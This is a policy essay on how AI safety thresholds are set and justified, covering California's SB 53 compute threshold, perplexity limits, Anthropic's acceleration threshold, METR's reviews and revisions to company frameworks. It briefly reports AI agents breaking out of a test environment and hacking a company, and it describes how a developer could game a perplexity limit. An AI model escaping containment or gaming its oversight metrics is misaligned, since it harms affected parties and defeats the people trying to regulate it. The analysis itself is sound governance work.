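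State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned the experts' advice into a narrower bill, SB 53, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above a set threshold. A later analysis by the California Assembly lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". These changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. Readers can see when the revenue figure changed and that opponents' objections prompted the change, but not why $500 million is the right amount.

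SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports. Only the legislature can now change the 10^26 compute threshold. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. It also favors definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because companies usually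 keep their figures secret.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 10^26 figure began as a stopgap in an order that gave no reasons for it and no longer applies, but its repeated use makes it look well supported.

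### Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's compute.

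*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the figures include the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the 10^26 threshold. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below the threshold, however capable they were.

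If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, the requirement falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. That is about 25 months if g is 3, and 15 months if g is 6. Even at the slower rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take only about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. A threshold of 10^25 today would therefore exempt more capable models than Biden's 10^26 did when he signed the order. The calculation is rough, because new algorithms don't help equally with every task or at every scale.

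Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. His comments appear in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He blamed reliance on the higher threshold for a gap in the law's coverage of an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have been enough to change this, because the duty to report an incident also depends on the kind of harm.

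A fixed compute threshold can also cover too much, because ordinary companies may cross it as computing gets cheaper. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected similarly in October 2026 to a federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A well-designed model may be dangerous below the threshold while a wasteful one is harmless above it, so moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A second condition, such as California's revenue threshold, can spare small companies without raising the compute threshold for everyone.

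Secrecy about compute also gives companies an advantage in the debate. In 2025 each company could work out which of its own models a threshold of 10^26 would miss, whereas legislators had to rely on estimates that were too high for Anthropic. Similarly, a curve designer who knows of a secret flaw can judge a proposed rule better than the public. Nothing suggests that Anthropic exploited this, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But a legislature choosing a threshold could first require developers to disclose their compute figures, at least to the officials who advise it.

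### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. For a text of n tokens, log-perplexity is

−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

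where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Better predictions give a lower value.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. Pachocki published it for 13 OpenAI models, tested on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

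However, perplexity misses what a model learns in later training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's value would have reflected almost none of that progress. Kaplan also considers the omission of later training a limitation, though he values the measure for research and published Anthropic's own figures in response.

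Developers can also game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. It would then predict every Z in the test text badly and seem weaker than it was. They still think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Somebody would also have to choose the test text and how to divide it into tokens, and both choices affect the score. Developers could train on the text if it were public, so it would have to be kept private, and its owner would face the same problems as the owner of a private benchmark.

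### How Anthropic declared its own threshold met

Companies usually define their thresholds by what a model can do. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies specify in advance in their safety frameworks which abilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

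Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress and, unusually, showed how Anthropic derived it. The threshold would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Anthropic estimated the average growth at 35-fold a year, so two years' growth was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. A reader could dispute the 35, or ask why Anthropic chose two years rather than three.

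On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended S-1 filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected acceleration is enough. Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, but outsiders cannot reproduce a company's expectations. A company selling shares may also benefit from telling investors that its progress is speeding up.

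Five days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. The factor of two in the 2024 policy was based on a different measure and an earlier, longer comparison period. METR also published a review of Anthropic's August risk report that month, saying the report had understated the acceleration.

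Readers can check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

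METR's earlier reviews are a reason not to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied the survey questions, some results from internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR had also seen five passages missing from the public version.

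### Revisions to company frameworks

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made nearly opposite changes to their lists of dangerous AI abilities. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities tracked by its Preparedness Framework, choosing to handle it through rules on how people may use its products. It published criteria for what the framework should track, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, citing its research on how AI systems manipulate people. The two categories are not identical, but both companies gave reasons, so readers can compare their arguments.

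OpenAI's April 2025 revision also allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

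Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. That may be right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023.

In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On 22 May the company announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The policy's change log recorded the amendment, so outsiders could see that it came eight days before the announcement. Those dates give readers reason to ask whether Anthropic weakened the standard in order to meet it, though they don't prove that it did.

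### Reasons as a form of provenance

A safety threshold needs a published argument for the number, an account of the alternatives, a date before the relevant results, and a log of every later change. Lawmakers could take the digits of a compute threshold from pi, setting it at 3.14 × 10^25, to show that they hadn't picked the digits to suit anybody. They would still have to choose between 10^25 and 10^26, and that choice determines which models the law covers. If they used a randomness beacon to choose, the threshold would be as useless as a random pass mark.

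The argument for 10^26 could start from the models the law was supposed to cover. Officials would list known models with their estimated compute, then count the worrying models that each of several thresholds would miss and the harmless ones it would include. They would also state how fast they expected algorithms to improve. If they assumed that the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year and it actually fell sixfold, everyone could see which assumption had failed. The record should also name whoever proposed the number, as under NIST's reforms after Dual_EC_DRBG.

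Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make AI developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and have outside experts review them. A company typically gives a model practice versions of dangerous tasks and treats failure as evidence that the model is safe. That inference assumes that the company has thought of every relevant danger, that a model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one, and that the testers got the model to do its best.

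The assumption about best efforts has failed in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A threshold of 50% would have classed the model as safe in the first test and dangerous in the second. Preregistering the threshold would not have prevented this, because the error was in the testing method.

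Forecasting future models requires further assumptions. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so it assumed that no model would go from clearly safe to dangerous within one such step. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify such an assumption, because warning signs might appear at the same time as the danger. Better algorithms can also make a model dangerous without more raw compute.

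They would stop development whenever a developer could not adequately justify its assumptions. Since they think many of these assumptions can't be justified today, this would probably halt work on the most advanced models. People who reject that conclusion can still accept the demand for disclosure, because a regulator may choose to tolerate an uncertain assumption but should know that it is doing so.

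### Round numbers, new knowledge and secret evidence

One reply is that round numbers are openly conventional, but this justifies only the rounding, not the choice of exponent. Nobody claims that danger begins at exactly 10^26 operations, just as nobody thinks that people become mature on the day they turn eighteen. Using powers of ten also leaves lawmakers fairly little freedom, since those who consider only 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 have four options, or two bits. This is a good reason to choose 10^26 over 1.2 × 10^26. But each step between the four options multiplies the threshold by ten, and the dispute between Anthropic and Sacks is about one such step.

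Others worry that a detailed justification would make thresholds harder to change as knowledge improves. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. It says SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value depends on whether California keeps updating its definition. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards.

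A record of reasons should make revision easier, because it shows what new evidence would count against the old number. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A legislature could do the same with a threshold, for example by requiring a new vote once algorithms had become ten times more efficient. Companies can revise their policies much faster than legislatures can revise laws, so they need stricter rules about timing. If a company changes a threshold after seeing a model's results, it can publish the verdict under both the old and new thresholds.

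The hardest objection to answer is that some evidence is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped novices with a biological weapon could help the next attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept this exception, and give the example of a document that would alert malicious people to a new threat. The information Anthropic removed from METR's assessment is harder to classify. If publishing it helped rivals move faster, that could increase the danger from AI, but it would also cost Anthropic money. Outsiders can't tell which of these concerns led to each redaction.

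Companies sometimes later decide to publish such secrets. Pachocki and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing their figures would help competitors, but thought the public interest mattered more. Anthropic released its perplexity figures a month after METR's redacted assessment. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz had suspected that the redacted evidence included similar figures, though he had no inside information.

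When evidence has to stay secret, Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see all of it and publish their conclusions, with complete reports going to company boards and sometimes to regulators. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, so it should know who pays them and who can edit their reports.

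A company could also publish a salted commitment to the redacted evidence, with a date for reconsidering whether to release that evidence. Commercial secrets often lose their value within a few years, and if the company then released the evidence, outsiders could check it against the commitment. Instructions for making a weapon may never be safe to release, so the public would have to keep relying on the auditors for those.
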